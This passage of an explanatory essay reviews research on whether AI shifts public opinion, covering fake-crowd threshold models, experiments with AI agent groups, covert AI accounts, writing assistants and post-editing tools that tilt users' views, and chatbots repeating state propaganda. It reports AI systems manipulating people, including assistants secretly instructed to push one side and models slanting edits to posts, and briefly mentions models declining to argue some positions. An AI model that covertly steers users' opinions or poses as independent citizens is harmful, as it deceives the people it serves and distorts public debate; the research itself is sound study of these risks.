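Real thresholds are unlikely to run neatly from 0 to 99. *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model* (2026) explains that when one person starts a cascade, somebody must be willing to join at one voice, somebody else at two, and so on, and a single gap stops it. If each of the 100 people has a random threshold, with every number from 0 to 99 equally likely, the chance that all of them speak is only about 3 per cent. One fake voice raises it to 9 per cent, five raise it to about 53 per cent, and ten to about 92 per cent.

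This case still favours the fakes, because the thresholds are spread evenly and someone is usually ready to join at every stage. Granovetter's own variant used a bell curve centred on a threshold of 25. With a standard deviation below about 12.2, no more than about six people act. Just above 12.2, nearly everyone does, although the average threshold is the same. *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (2026) finds that for a wide class of distributions, a single instigator is not enough to start large-scale action.

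The model also simplifies by assuming that everyone hears every voice and counts them all equally. According to *On Influence, Stable Behavior, and the Most Influential Individuals in Networks* (2013), Granovetter thought a person's threshold depended on the situation and could change even within a single one. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes cascades less sensitive to small differences between groups. This makes sense because someone who speaks on impulse can bridge a gap just as a fake account can.

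Nobody has measured people's thresholds for defending, for example, an unpopular immigration policy, so the model can't predict what a swarm would achieve. But in the model, public opinion can shift a lot without any change in private opinion, and a campaign that failed may have needed just one more account or a thousand more.

### Committed minorities

Damon Centola and colleagues tested a related idea with real people in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018). People in groups of 20 to 30 earned money by agreeing with their partners on a name for a picture. After a group had settled on a name, people working with the researchers began to insist on a different one. They usually failed when they made up less than about 25 per cent of the group, but at around that size they could win over most of the others.

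The 25 per cent figure may not hold in politics. The participants had no reason to care which name won, and they lost money whenever they failed to match their partner. Someone who opposes abortion cares about the issue and isn't paid to agree with others. The figure is also a share of the people someone interacts with, not of the country. A swarm could never make up a quarter of an electorate, but it might need only a dozen accounts to make up a quarter of the regulars in a local discussion group.

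### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Several experiments have exposed people to AI agents that agree with each other. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the number of agents matters, separately from the amount of argument. One, three or five agents, openly labelled as AI, presented the same arguments to 93 participants. When the agents disagreed with a participant, three agents shifted opinions by an average of 0.51 points towards their side on a six-point scale, while a single agent shifted them 0.16 points away. Participants also felt more pressure to agree with a group than with a single agent.

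Five agents were no more persuasive than three, and on one of the two topics the number of agents made no detectable difference. Each condition had only about 30 people, so the results could easily change in a larger study. Still, the results suggest that people respond to the number of apparent speakers even when the extra speakers add nothing new.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, varied how agreement among AI agents developed. Their 127 participants each chatted with three agents over four rounds and repeatedly reported their opinion and how confident they were in it. For some participants, all three agents disagreed with them throughout. For others, one agent disagreed and two agreed. For a third group, one agent disagreed from the start and the other two switched to its position, one in the third round and one in the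 fourth.

On factual questions, unanimous opposition produced the fastest and largest changes of opinion. When the agents switched sides one by one, participants' confidence rose later but ended up higher than when a single agent dissented to the end. Lee and Lee think a growing majority can feel like accumulating evidence. The main measure records the size of each change but not its direction, which is a weakness because some participants hardened their original view. On questions of value, such as policy preferences, the effects were smaller and less consistent.

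*Social Conformity to Bots* (2026) also found more conformity on facts than on policy. Seventy-two students at Heidelberg University answered questions alone and then again after seeing the unanimous answers of three bots. The conformity score on general knowledge was 63.4 per cent, where 100 per cent would mean adopting the bots' answer at every opportunity. On economic policy, students moved 22.9 per cent of the way towards the bots' position. No comparison group answered twice without seeing the bots, so some of that movement may be ordinary inconsistency.

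It makes sense to defer to others about a fact, such as the location of the Cape of Good Hope, because they may know it, but there is less reason to defer to them about a policy question such as taxes. The Overton window mostly concerns policy questions, so the larger effects found for facts are a poor guide to how faked agreement would shift it.

Groups can also adopt shared habits without anyone trying to persuade them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had groups of 24 describe the same abstract shape over 40 rounds. In each round, players worked with a new random partner and earned more the more similar their two descriptions were. The researchers varied how many of the 24 were AI agents:

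| AI agents in the group | People in the group | Similarity of final descriptions, compared with the all-human group |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 21 | 8% higher |
| 33.3% | 16 | 23% lower |
| 50% | 12 | 15% lower |
| 75% | 6 | 4% higher |

When there were few agents, the humans led and the agents adapted to them. When agents made up a third or a half of the group, the humans and agents diverged. At 75 per cent, the group converged again, but with the agents leading. Human-led groups described a sitting rabbit, while the AI-led group described triangles and squares. The people in the AI-led group adopted its description despite agreeing with it less than people in the human-led group agreed with theirs. This resembles preference falsification on a very small scale.

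The agents held a third or a half of the places, well above 25 per cent, and still did not take over. This doesn't contradict Centola's result, because the agents had no agreed description to push and there was no established convention to overturn. When Chen and colleagues instructed the agents in a one-third group to stick firmly to their own wording, the group converged even less, although the agents had more influence on the ideas in the final descriptions. The larger problem is that the main comparison involved only 79 people in five groups, and the AI-led result rests on six of them.

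Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*. Their network of half humans and half AI converged more than an all-human one on whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. But they ran each of these two networks only once, and they asked participants to choose the statement the group would most likely agree with, which itself encourages convergence.

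### Comments under news and political posts

A person who meets a swarm would probably scroll past a few comments rather than have a long conversation. Lu, Lim and Yin (2025) studied a situation closer to this in *Understanding the Effects of Large Language Model (LLM)-driven Adversarial Social Influences*. They asked 176 Americans to judge whether political news stories were real or fake. Everyone saw three comments by earlier human participants. Some also saw three comments or replies by GPT-4o, which called real stories fake and fake stories real.

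The AI text made people less accurate (by about a quarter of a standard deviation) and less willing to share real news, but no more willing to share fake news. Accuracy fell mainly when a story conflicted with the participant's politics, so the comments may have worked partly by giving people an excuse to disbelieve what they already disliked. The experiment can't separate the effect of apparent agreement from that of the arguments in the comments. It also measured beliefs about facts rather than beliefs about what other people think.

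The closest evidence on political norms comes from comments written by humans. For *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) worked with Color of Change, an American racial justice organisation. In a survey experiment with 3,868 people, two opposing comments under each of three posts made attitudes less progressive by 0.12 standard deviations. The share willing to donate to the organisation fell by 5.3 percentage points, from 73 per cent. Supportive comments had no detectable effect on attitudes or willingness to donate.

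Donati and Song also paid participants to guess accurately how many others agreed with a conservative statement about race. After seeing the opposing comments, Democrats thought progressive views were less common. Republicans' guesses did not change significantly, and independents' did not change at all. The effects on attitudes were similar across parties, so a change in perceived norms can't fully explain them.

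Their field experiment, which reached about a million Facebook users, does not fit the spiral of silence well. Opposing comments increased reactions, comments and shares by 43 per cent compared with posts without comments, and most of the additional activity supported the original post. Visible opposition can apparently provoke a post's supporters into speaking. But the increase was from a base of about one user in 5,000, so the users who responded may be the hard core that Noelle-Neumann expected to speak up anyway.

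None of the experiments described here has shown that AI accounts posing as independent citizens can change what people think is acceptable to say about a political issue. A test would need to hide who is behind the accounts, vary the number of accounts while keeping the arguments constant, and ask people what they think others believe and what they could say without a penalty. It would also need to check some weeks later whether those people speak differently. Each of the studies above does only some of this.

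### Whether people would discount suspected bots

Critics can reply that fake crowds are self-defeating, because as people learn that many accounts are machines, they should stop treating strangers' comments as evidence of public opinion. Some of the experiments support this. In the description game, participants' willingness to adopt a partner's wording was nearly half a point lower on a five-point scale when they took the partner to be AI. When the agents in Lee and Lee's study sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often suspected coordinated pressure and resisted it.

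But people don't reliably discount voices they know are artificial. Song and colleagues told participants that they were talking to AI agents, and the group still put pressure on them. The Heidelberg students were clearly told that the other players were bots, yet 90 per cent did not mention this when they described those players afterwards. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people playing a cooperation game rated what was socially acceptable almost the same way whether the researchers labelled the group as human or AI. None of these settings involved a heated political dispute, where people have more reason to be suspicious, but a real swarm would not be labelled as AI.

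Because fake accounts are cheap, people who run them can also offset some of readers' scepticism by adding more. If readers give each suspicious account a tenth of the weight they would give a real person, ten such accounts still count as much as one person, at least until there are so many that readers grow more suspicious.

Readers would also discount what real people say, since they often can't tell which accounts are fake. In the earlier example of 100 people with thresholds from 0 to 99, everyone spoke without any help from a machine. If each of them counted every voice as half a voice, the first speaker would no longer be enough to prompt the second person to speak, and the other 99 would stay silent.

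## The view that everyday AI tools shift opinion by rewording and summarising

AI could also shift opinion without anyone running a campaign. Millions of people use the same few systems to polish posts, summarise articles and look up political questions. A system that leans slightly one way can pass that lean on to everyone who uses it, even if its makers didn't intend it. Researchers use the term "AI-mediated communication" for human messages that an AI system drafts, rewrites, summarises or explains before others read them.

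### How many people use AI for politics

Explicit political use of chatbots is still fairly rare. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8 per cent of the 5,273 American adults surveyed by the Pew Research Center in October 2026 said they were using chatbots for information about the midterm elections. About half of adults use chatbots for some purpose. Most of the 8 per cent wanted to know about candidates or issues. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes some voters who also ask whom to vote for.

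Eight per cent of American adults is about 20 million people, which is enough to matter in a close election but a small share for moving a national norm. If conversations shifted each of them by 10 points on a 100-point scale, the average across all adults would move by 0.8 points.

However, the survey question doesn't cover most of what this view is about. People who ask a chatbot to tidy up a post on immigration or explain what a carbon tax is aren't looking for election information. About 42 per cent of chatbot users search for information with them, according to McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). That is roughly a fifth of all adults, though most of their searches surely have nothing to do with politics.

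### How models change the posts they edit

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, gave nine language models human-written texts on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. They told the models to turn an argument into a social media post or improve an existing post, while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. Anyone can download eight of the models, and the ninth was GPT-5.6 Luna.

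Software then scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with texts that people had labelled. For the main results, the researchers kept only edits that stayed on the writer's side of the issue, since few people would publish a post that contradicts their own view. Even with this restriction, Google's Gemma 3 moved Twitter posts towards "in favour" on five of six topics and towards "against" on the sixth, atheism. The other models mostly shifted posts in the same directions, perhaps because they were trained on much the same internet text.

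The five topics include both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Hardly any political outlook favours both, so part of the lean may come from a tendency to make text sound more positive. That can't explain the lean on atheism, though. The lean also changed predictably when the researchers gave the models an ideology. As the instructions became more conservative, the lean in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed.

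A model's stated opinion poorly predicts how it will edit posts. The correlation between the two was only 0.41, and on atheism the models expressed a favourable opinion but edited posts against it. One weakness of the study is that no human readers checked whether the edited posts came across differently. LinkedIn offered a button for improving posts for more than two years but has since withdrawn it.

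Other tools explain posts to readers instead of editing them for writers. X has an "Explain this post" feature, in which its AI model Grok writes three sentences of context. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced the feature from X's published instructions and ran it five times on each of 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. For pro-choice posts, 35 per cent of Grok's claims supported the post's position and 10 per cent opposed it, while for pro-life posts, most of the claims supported it and 4 per cent opposed it. The researchers estimate the gap in support at 24 percentage points, give or take about 15.

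Tsirtsis and colleagues then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. Without the one asking for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives", the difference between pro-life and pro-choice posts was no longer statistically significant. That guideline doesn't mention abortion, so a company could tilt explanations of a topic it never considered. A company could also do this deliberately, and they doubt that European law would prevent it. The audit covered only abortion, and all the posts dated from 2016.

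### How a small lean could grow in a network

Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of opinion formation, by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, to work out when a slight change to each post would matter. In the model, each person has an innate opinion between 0 and 1. In every round, their new opinion is a weighted average of that innate opinion, with weight λ (their stubbornness), and what their neighbours appear to think, with weight 1 − λ.

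The AI alters how the neighbours appear. If a neighbour's opinion is x, others see

mx + (1 − m)ν

where ν is the one opinion that the AI leaves unchanged and m is the share of the original that survives the edit. An AI with ν = 0.8 pulls everybody's posts towards 0.8, and the smaller m is, the harder it pulls.

The algebra is simplest when everyone is equally stubborn and starts from the same opinion x0, because it then doesn't matter who listens to whom. The opinion in the next round is

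λx0 + (1 − λ)[mx + (1 − m)ν]

and opinions stop moving once this equals x. Solving for x gives the equilibrium:

x* = [λx0 + (1 − λ)(1 − m)ν] / [1 − m(1 − λ)]

Suppose x0 = 0.5, λ = 0.2, m = 0.9 and ν = 0.8. The first edit turns 0.5 into 0.53. People give a fifth of the weight to their starting opinion, so their opinion after the first round is 0.524. In the second round, the AI edits 0.524 to 0.552, and opinions rise to 0.541. Each step is smaller than the last, and opinions settle at 0.164/0.28, or about 0.586. The total shift of 0.086 is almost three times the 0.03 that the first edit adds.

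The result depends heavily on stubbornness. With the other numbers unchanged:

| Weight people give their starting opinion (λ) | Opinion at equilibrium | Total shift, compared with one edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.642 | 4.7 times as large |
| 0.2 | 0.586 | 2.9 times as large |
| 0.5 | 0.527 | 0.9 times as large |
| 0.8 | 0.507 | 0.2 times as large |

So the network amplifies the lean only if people give more weight to their neighbours' opinions than to their own initial opinions. On issues where people hold firmly to party loyalties, it would shrink the lean instead.

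The formula also assumes that the AI edits every expression of opinion in every round, always towards the same point, and that readers take the edited text at face value. With fewer users, the total shift is smaller. If only one person in ten used the tool, and those users were spread evenly through the network, the equilibrium in the example would be 0.512 instead of 0.586. The model also leaves out news events and politicians, whose effects could easily exceed a shift of that size. But it may understate the AI's effect, because it assumes that using the tool doesn't change the writer's own mind.

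Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users. They invented the users' opinions and stubbornness, but estimated the editing patterns from Gemma's actual edits. When 60 per cent of users had the AI edit their posts about abortion, the average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the effect of one round of edits, the highest value across many settings. The shift was largest when the population was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side. In the simple formula, the multiplier can't exceed (1 − λ)/λ, so reaching 8.9 would require people to give their own starting opinion a weight (λ) of only about 0.1. The simulated edits followed a less regular pattern, so that limit does not strictly apply to them.

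### Writing assistants and the writer's own views

Experiments suggest that AI writing assistants can change their users' opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

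People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The effect was largest among people who finished quickly, so some of it was laziness, but it persisted among those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of the group with the favourable assistant called social media good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the unaided group. Both assistants shifted attitudes by about 0.2 standard deviations.

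Few participants noticed. Even when the assistant argued against their own view, only 30 per cent thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues tested the idea again with 2,582 participants and more divisive topics, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. People who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The suggestions also had more effect than similar text that simply appeared on the page. Warning people before or after the task didn't help, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

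Even participants who accepted none of the suggestions moved towards the AI's position. Comparing them with the unaided group is less reliable than the main result, because they chose for themselves whether to accept suggestions. But people who reject every suggestion probably tend to disagree with the AI to begin with, since participants in the 2023 experiment who disagreed with it accepted fewer suggestions. That would make a shift towards the AI harder to detect, so self-selection is unlikely to explain the shift.

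One explanation, from *Reactive Writers* (2026), is that people who write with inline AI suggestions spend less time searching their memory for things to say and more time judging and elaborating on the suggestions. Even rejecting a suggestion means thinking about it, and the writer's own argument may never come to mind.

In both sets of experiments, the researchers made the assistant much more one-sided than an ordinary one. The results therefore show what a company could achieve deliberately, or what a strong accidental bias would do. The researchers also measured attitudes minutes after the writing. A later section covers how long such effects last and what a chatbot can do over several weeks.

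### How readers see people who write with AI

People often learn what others think by reading what they write, so a tool that changes how writers come across could alter perceived norms even if no writer changed their mind. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political proposals. An AI model then produced a version from the writer's rating, notes or full paragraph, which the writer could edit until it reflected their opinion. Writers edited the AI's version only 23 per cent of the time and preferred it to their own in 63 per cent of cases.

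About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. The AI versions made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. They also made the writers seem friendlier, better educated and less angry. All three models had these effects, which were weaker but still present when the model had the writer's full paragraph to work from.

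A reader who relied on such posts would think that people hold firmer views than they do. This is an inference, because the study did not ask readers to estimate public opinion. When the study tested persuasion on new readers, AI versions moved them 1.4 points further than human ones, and the whole advantage came from the paragraphs in which AI had most changed how the writer came across.

Most writers said they didn't want to seem more extreme, so the researchers built a system that generated several versions and picked the one closest to the writer's own stance. This cut the added extremity by more than half. But it also made the writers sound less clear and confident, so they preferred the AI's version in 49 per cent of cases, down from 59, which gives a company that competes for users little reason to adopt the system.

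Röttger and colleagues found that AI pushes writers away from the middle, whereas the network model's formula has it pull everyone towards a single point. If supporters and opponents moved outwards equally, the average opinion would stay the same. Both findings could still be true if AI moves one side further than the other. For example, if AI makes a supporter's post read as 77 instead of 70 and an opponent's as 29 instead of 30, both seem more extreme, but the average rises from 50 to 53.

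### The positions a model will argue for

An AI assistant may refuse to help someone express an unusual opinion. *POW* mapped these limits by plotting each model's window on the Political Compass. Each model wrote essays on the test's 62 statements, first without a role, to show its default position, and then as each of eight extreme characters, such as an authoritarian left-winger. Another model rated how far each essay agreed with the statement.

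| Model | Economic score (negative is left) | Social score (negative is liberal) | Share of the compass inside its window |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3% |
| GPT-4 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 45.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.2 | −6.3 | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −5.1 | −5.1 | 67.5% |

Most models defaulted to the economic left and to social liberalism. Newer models tended to lean further that way by default, but they would also argue for a wider range of positions. So a model's default position and the range it will argue for can change separately, as Sherif found with people. Most models would not write strongly authoritarian essays, whether left or right, or essays that strongly combined free-market economics with social liberalism, a position libertarian politicians openly defend.

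A narrow window may mean that a model is bad at playing a part, rather than that its developer considers a view unacceptable. The researchers themselves describe models as unwilling or unable. They ran each essay only once, on models that are now at least a year old. More importantly, the study measures models, not their users. A refusal might suggest to someone that their opinion is unacceptable, but they might equally think the company is being overcautious.

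### Overton pluralism

Some researchers want models to present the window instead of taking a position within it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls this Overton pluralism, in which a model's response includes every reasonable answer to the question. The paper also describes steerable pluralism, in which a model adopts a particular perspective on request, and distributional pluralism, in which its answers vary in the same proportions as a population's. If 70 per cent of a country supports a policy, an Overton-pluralistic model explains both sides every time, while a distributionally pluralistic model backs the policy in 70 per cent of its answers.

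*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes two measures. Coverage is the share of the positions people actually defend that the model mentions. Validity is the share of the positions the model mentions that people actually defend. If people defend five positions on rent control, and a model mentions three of them plus one that nobody defends, its coverage is 3/5 and its validity is 3/4. A model that listed every imaginable position would have full coverage but low validity.

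Both measures require someone to list the positions people defend. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* suggests surveying a population and grouping similar answers. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) objects that it is hard to determine what counts as reasonable, and for whom. If Republicans and Democrats have separate windows, a single national list will include positions that one party finds outrageous or omit positions that one party finds normal. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* suggests letting the list vary by group, but someone would then have to choose the groups.

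An Overton-pluralistic model could therefore affect the window it is meant to describe. If it relies on last year's survey, it will keep leaving out a position that has since become respectable. It may also make a fringe position look more accepted than it is by listing it neutrally among reasonable options. Both effects can occur even if the model isn't biased towards any position, and both grow as more people rely on the same list.

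### Text written for models to find

Anyone who wants to influence AI answers can publish text for the AI to pick up, either in training or when it searches the web. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network of websites, mentioned in the last section, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), whose developers exclude the network from their training data, cites an audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their answers.

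Later evidence suggests that this flood matters less than ordinary source selection. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) analysed 18,263 answers that four AI assistants gave to questions about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6 per cent of answers in Russian, 9.8 per cent in English and 4.0 per cent in Latvian. The Pravda network made up only 1 per cent of these citations, and most of the rest went to Russian state media and institutions that operate openly. The share didn't rise before the election, so the researchers mainly blame how assistants choose sources, not a coordinated operation.

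The answers were generally factual, but they rarely identified these sources as state-affiliated. This could affect countries where language groups have separate Overton windows. Latvians who ask in Russian see Russian state-affiliated outlets cited as ordinary references, while those who ask in Latvian seldom see them.

Other tests produced many more false claims because their questions were harder. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) focused on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover, such as the supposed capture of the Ukrainian town of Volnoye. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims in about 70 per cent of 128 answers. When they did, Mistral presented the claim as true 48 per cent of the time and Claude 28 per cent. Mistral's eight answers to the Volnoye question ranged from finding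 no evidence of the capture to reporting it as fact.

The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. About one in six supported or amplified the claims and 52 per cent refuted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). The remaining 31 per cent used the outlet's stories without naming the source.

These tests show what models will repeat when someone asks about the relevant subject. Few people will ask about Volnoye, and none of the three studies measured whether readers believed the answers. An operator who wants to influence many people would have to get them interested in a topic before mainstream outlets cover it.

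### Whether AI tools pull opinion towards the centre

A rival prediction, for which there is some evidence, is that these tools will narrow opinion towards the political centre or towards what experts think. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) found that Llama 2 usually answered contested questions with a plain yes or no before its developers trained it to be a helpful assistant, and mostly presented both sides afterwards. Its answers also became more alike, so each user saw more perspectives but nearly the same text as other users. Röttger and colleagues likewise found that AI-assisted paragraphs gave more uniform impressions than human ones on 22 of 29 measures.

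But views can become more uniform without moving toward the centre. In that study, writers became more alike while seeming more extreme, probably because hesitant writers gained the most confidence from AI. The edited posts in the study by Tsirtsis and colleagues leaned to one side, and most default positions in *POW* were well to the left of centre. Neutral answers don't guarantee a wide range of views. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites research by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which models that covered more viewpoints tended to score lower on political neutrality.

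The case that AI tools pull opinion towards expert views is stronger, at least where experts have written a lot. Chatbots can talk people out of conspiracy theories, and the Latvian answers were mostly accurate even when they cited state media. GDI's results show that the pull weakens on subjects that reliable sources have not covered. Many political questions also have no expert consensus to move towards, because people disagree about values.

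The network model shows how opinions could move closer together without becoming more central. Suppose two camps start at 0.3 and 0.7, their members listen only to their own side, and both use the AI from the earlier example, which pulls towards 0.8. The camps settle at about 0.44 and 0.73. The gap between them shrinks from 0.4 to 0.29, which would count as moderation in a survey of polarisation. But both camps have moved in the same direction, and their midpoint has risen from 0.5 to 0.586.

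## The view that AI content will change little

Sceptics accept that AI can persuade people in experiments but doubt that this matters much elsewhere. They argue that people were already writing more political text than anyone could read, so AI-generated text doesn't fill a shortage. Campaigns lack the attention and trust of people who don't already agree with them.

### Attention and trust

In *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) examine the fear that AI will flood elections with falsehoods. For this fear to come true, AI would have to produce more false content than reliable content, and people would have to see the false content and be persuaded by it. They assume for the sake of argument that AI will add falsehoods, but they call getting attention "the main bottleneck" because voters are swamped with messages at election time and most get their news from a few sources they trust.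 Simon and Altay acknowledge that AI content could matter more on subjects that other sources barely cover, such as the supposed capture of Volnoye.

People who hold this view also argue that demand limits the spread of falsehoods more than supply does. Someone who wants to read that vaccines are dangerous can already find plenty of websites that say so. Making a fake more realistic may not make it much more persuasive either, because viewers judge a video largely by who shares it. They are more likely to believe a blurry phone clip from the BBC than a sharp one from a stranger.

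This argument applies best to mass-produced posts and articles from unknown sources. It applies less well to AI editing tools, because they alter posts by a writer whose friends already trust them and were going to read the posts anyway.

### Reach, effect and persistence

The sceptics' case rests on some simple arithmetic:

shift in average opinion = share of people reached × effect on each of them × share of the effect that lasts

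Suppose a message moves the people who see it by 3 points on a 100-point scale and reaches 1 per cent of voters. The average across all voters moves by 0.01 × 3, or 0.03 points. If a third of the effect remains by election day, the shift is 0.01 points.

The table compares this message with two others. Its figures are invented, except for the 13 points, which is roughly what AI achieved in the contest with human persuaders.

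| Message | Voters reached | Effect on each | Share that lasts | Shift in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media post | 1% | 3 points | one third | 0.01 points |
| Conversation with an AI | 1% | 13 points | one third | 0.04 points |
| Television advert | 60% | 1 point | one third | 0.20 points |

A weak message can have the largest total effect if enough people see it. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers spend too much effort measuring effects per person. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. In a contest with human persuaders, AI was less than three times as persuasive as random laypeople, so a campaign would gain more from tripling its audience than from replacing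 amateurs with AI.

Persistence is harder to measure. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of a short article or video clip can last for up to a week. They also estimated that testing whether the effects of repeated exposure to partisan media accumulate would require an unrealistic number of participants. The formula is therefore easier to apply to a single message than to something people encounter every day.

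### Advertising and canvassing before AI

Political scientists had measured small effects from political advertising before AI chatbots were widely used. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments with 34,000 people, run in 29 weeks of the 2016 American presidential campaign. Participants were randomly assigned to watch real campaign adverts or one for car insurance. On average, a campaign advert moved ratings of the candidate it targeted by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points out of 100. Voting intentions moved by 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

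Coppock and colleagues found little sign that the small average effect hid large effects on some voters. Attack adverts worked about as well as positive ones, and people in swing states responded much like people elsewhere.

These experiments measured the effect of one more advert in a campaign that had already aired hundreds of thousands, so the whole campaign could have had a much larger effect. Simon and Altay cite two experiments that made larger changes to people's exposure. Aggarwal and colleagues showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 adverts each over eight months and found minimal impact. Allcott and colleagues removed political adverts from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and detected no effect on polarisation, turnout or views of the candidates.

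Personal contact does little better in general elections. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled earlier field experiments on canvassing, phone calls, mail and adverts:

| Type of contest and timing | Average effect on votes or voting intentions (percentage points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.6 |
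| General election, earlier contact, measured immediately | 2.1 | −0.2 to 4.5 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.6 | −2.5 to 1.4 |
| Ballot measures | 3.2 | 1.4 to 5.0 |

The estimate for the last two months is about one persuaded voter in 800. Kalla and Broockman then ran nine studies with a national canvassing organisation, and the average effect was again zero. They think that by the end of a campaign, voters have heard the arguments they care about and can rely on the candidates' party labels. Ballot measures have no party labels, which leaves more room for persuasion.

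That exception matters because Overton's window contains policies rather than candidates. In the AI experiments, opinions also shifted much more on legalising psychedelics than on Trump and Harris. The near-zero effects in general elections are therefore a poor guide to how AI could affect support for an unfamiliar policy.

Canvassers are a better guide to how much persuasion is lost outside the laboratory. Professional canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points in the contest with AI, but canvassing changed hardly any votes in general elections. The comparison is rough because the contest measured opinions on policies, while the election studies measured support for candidates. Still, if AI conversations lose as much of their effect in a real campaign, they will change few votes despite being twice as persuasive as canvassers.

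Campaigns can sometimes win more votes by targeting persuadable voters. In a summary for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that one organisation used early experiments to identify these voters. In one state, targeting them gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls, experience and intuition. Few campaigns can afford such experiments with human canvassers, but AI might make them cheaper.

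### The Russian Twitter operation of 2016

The closest precedent for an AI swarm is the Twitter accounts that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran during the 2016 campaign, many of them posing as Americans. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) linked the survey answers of 1,496 American users to the posts in their feeds. They estimate that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one of the agency's posts.

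That number exaggerates the operation's reach, because 1 per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure and 10 per cent for 98 per cent. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans saw about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did, so the posts mostly reached people who were already likely to vote for Trump.

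Eady and colleagues surveyed the same people before and during the campaign. They found no link between exposure to the posts and changes in users' positions on eight issues, in how far apart they thought the candidates were, or in their votes. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because the researchers could not randomly assign people to see the posts. For nearly all the issue and polarisation measures, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. An effect large enough to matter is still possible, since the effect of the biased writing assistants was also about 0.2.

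AI would make such accounts cheaper and more convincing, but it wouldn't automatically put their posts in more people's feeds. Most users saw the Russian posts because ordinary accounts they followed had shared them. A swarm of AI accounts that joined existing communities might reach more people, but real members would still have to share its posts.

### The 2024 elections and Simon's revised view

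Before 2024, many commentators predicted that AI would disrupt that year's elections. Simon and Altay reviewed what happened and found little AI content among the falsehoods that spread:

- In India, researchers found AI content in about 1 per cent of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages.
- In the British general election, the Alan Turing Institute confirmed 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes.
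- In the United States, about 6 per cent of the election misinformation that the News Literacy Project tracked involved AI.
- Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms during that year's elections.

Politicians' own false statements and old pictures with new captions mattered more than AI-generated content. Even in Slovakia, where a fake recording of a pro-European candidate went viral two days before the 2023 election, Simon and Altay think distrust of institutions and existing pro-Russian feeling better explain the result. They conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects of AI content on elections, but not subtler ones.

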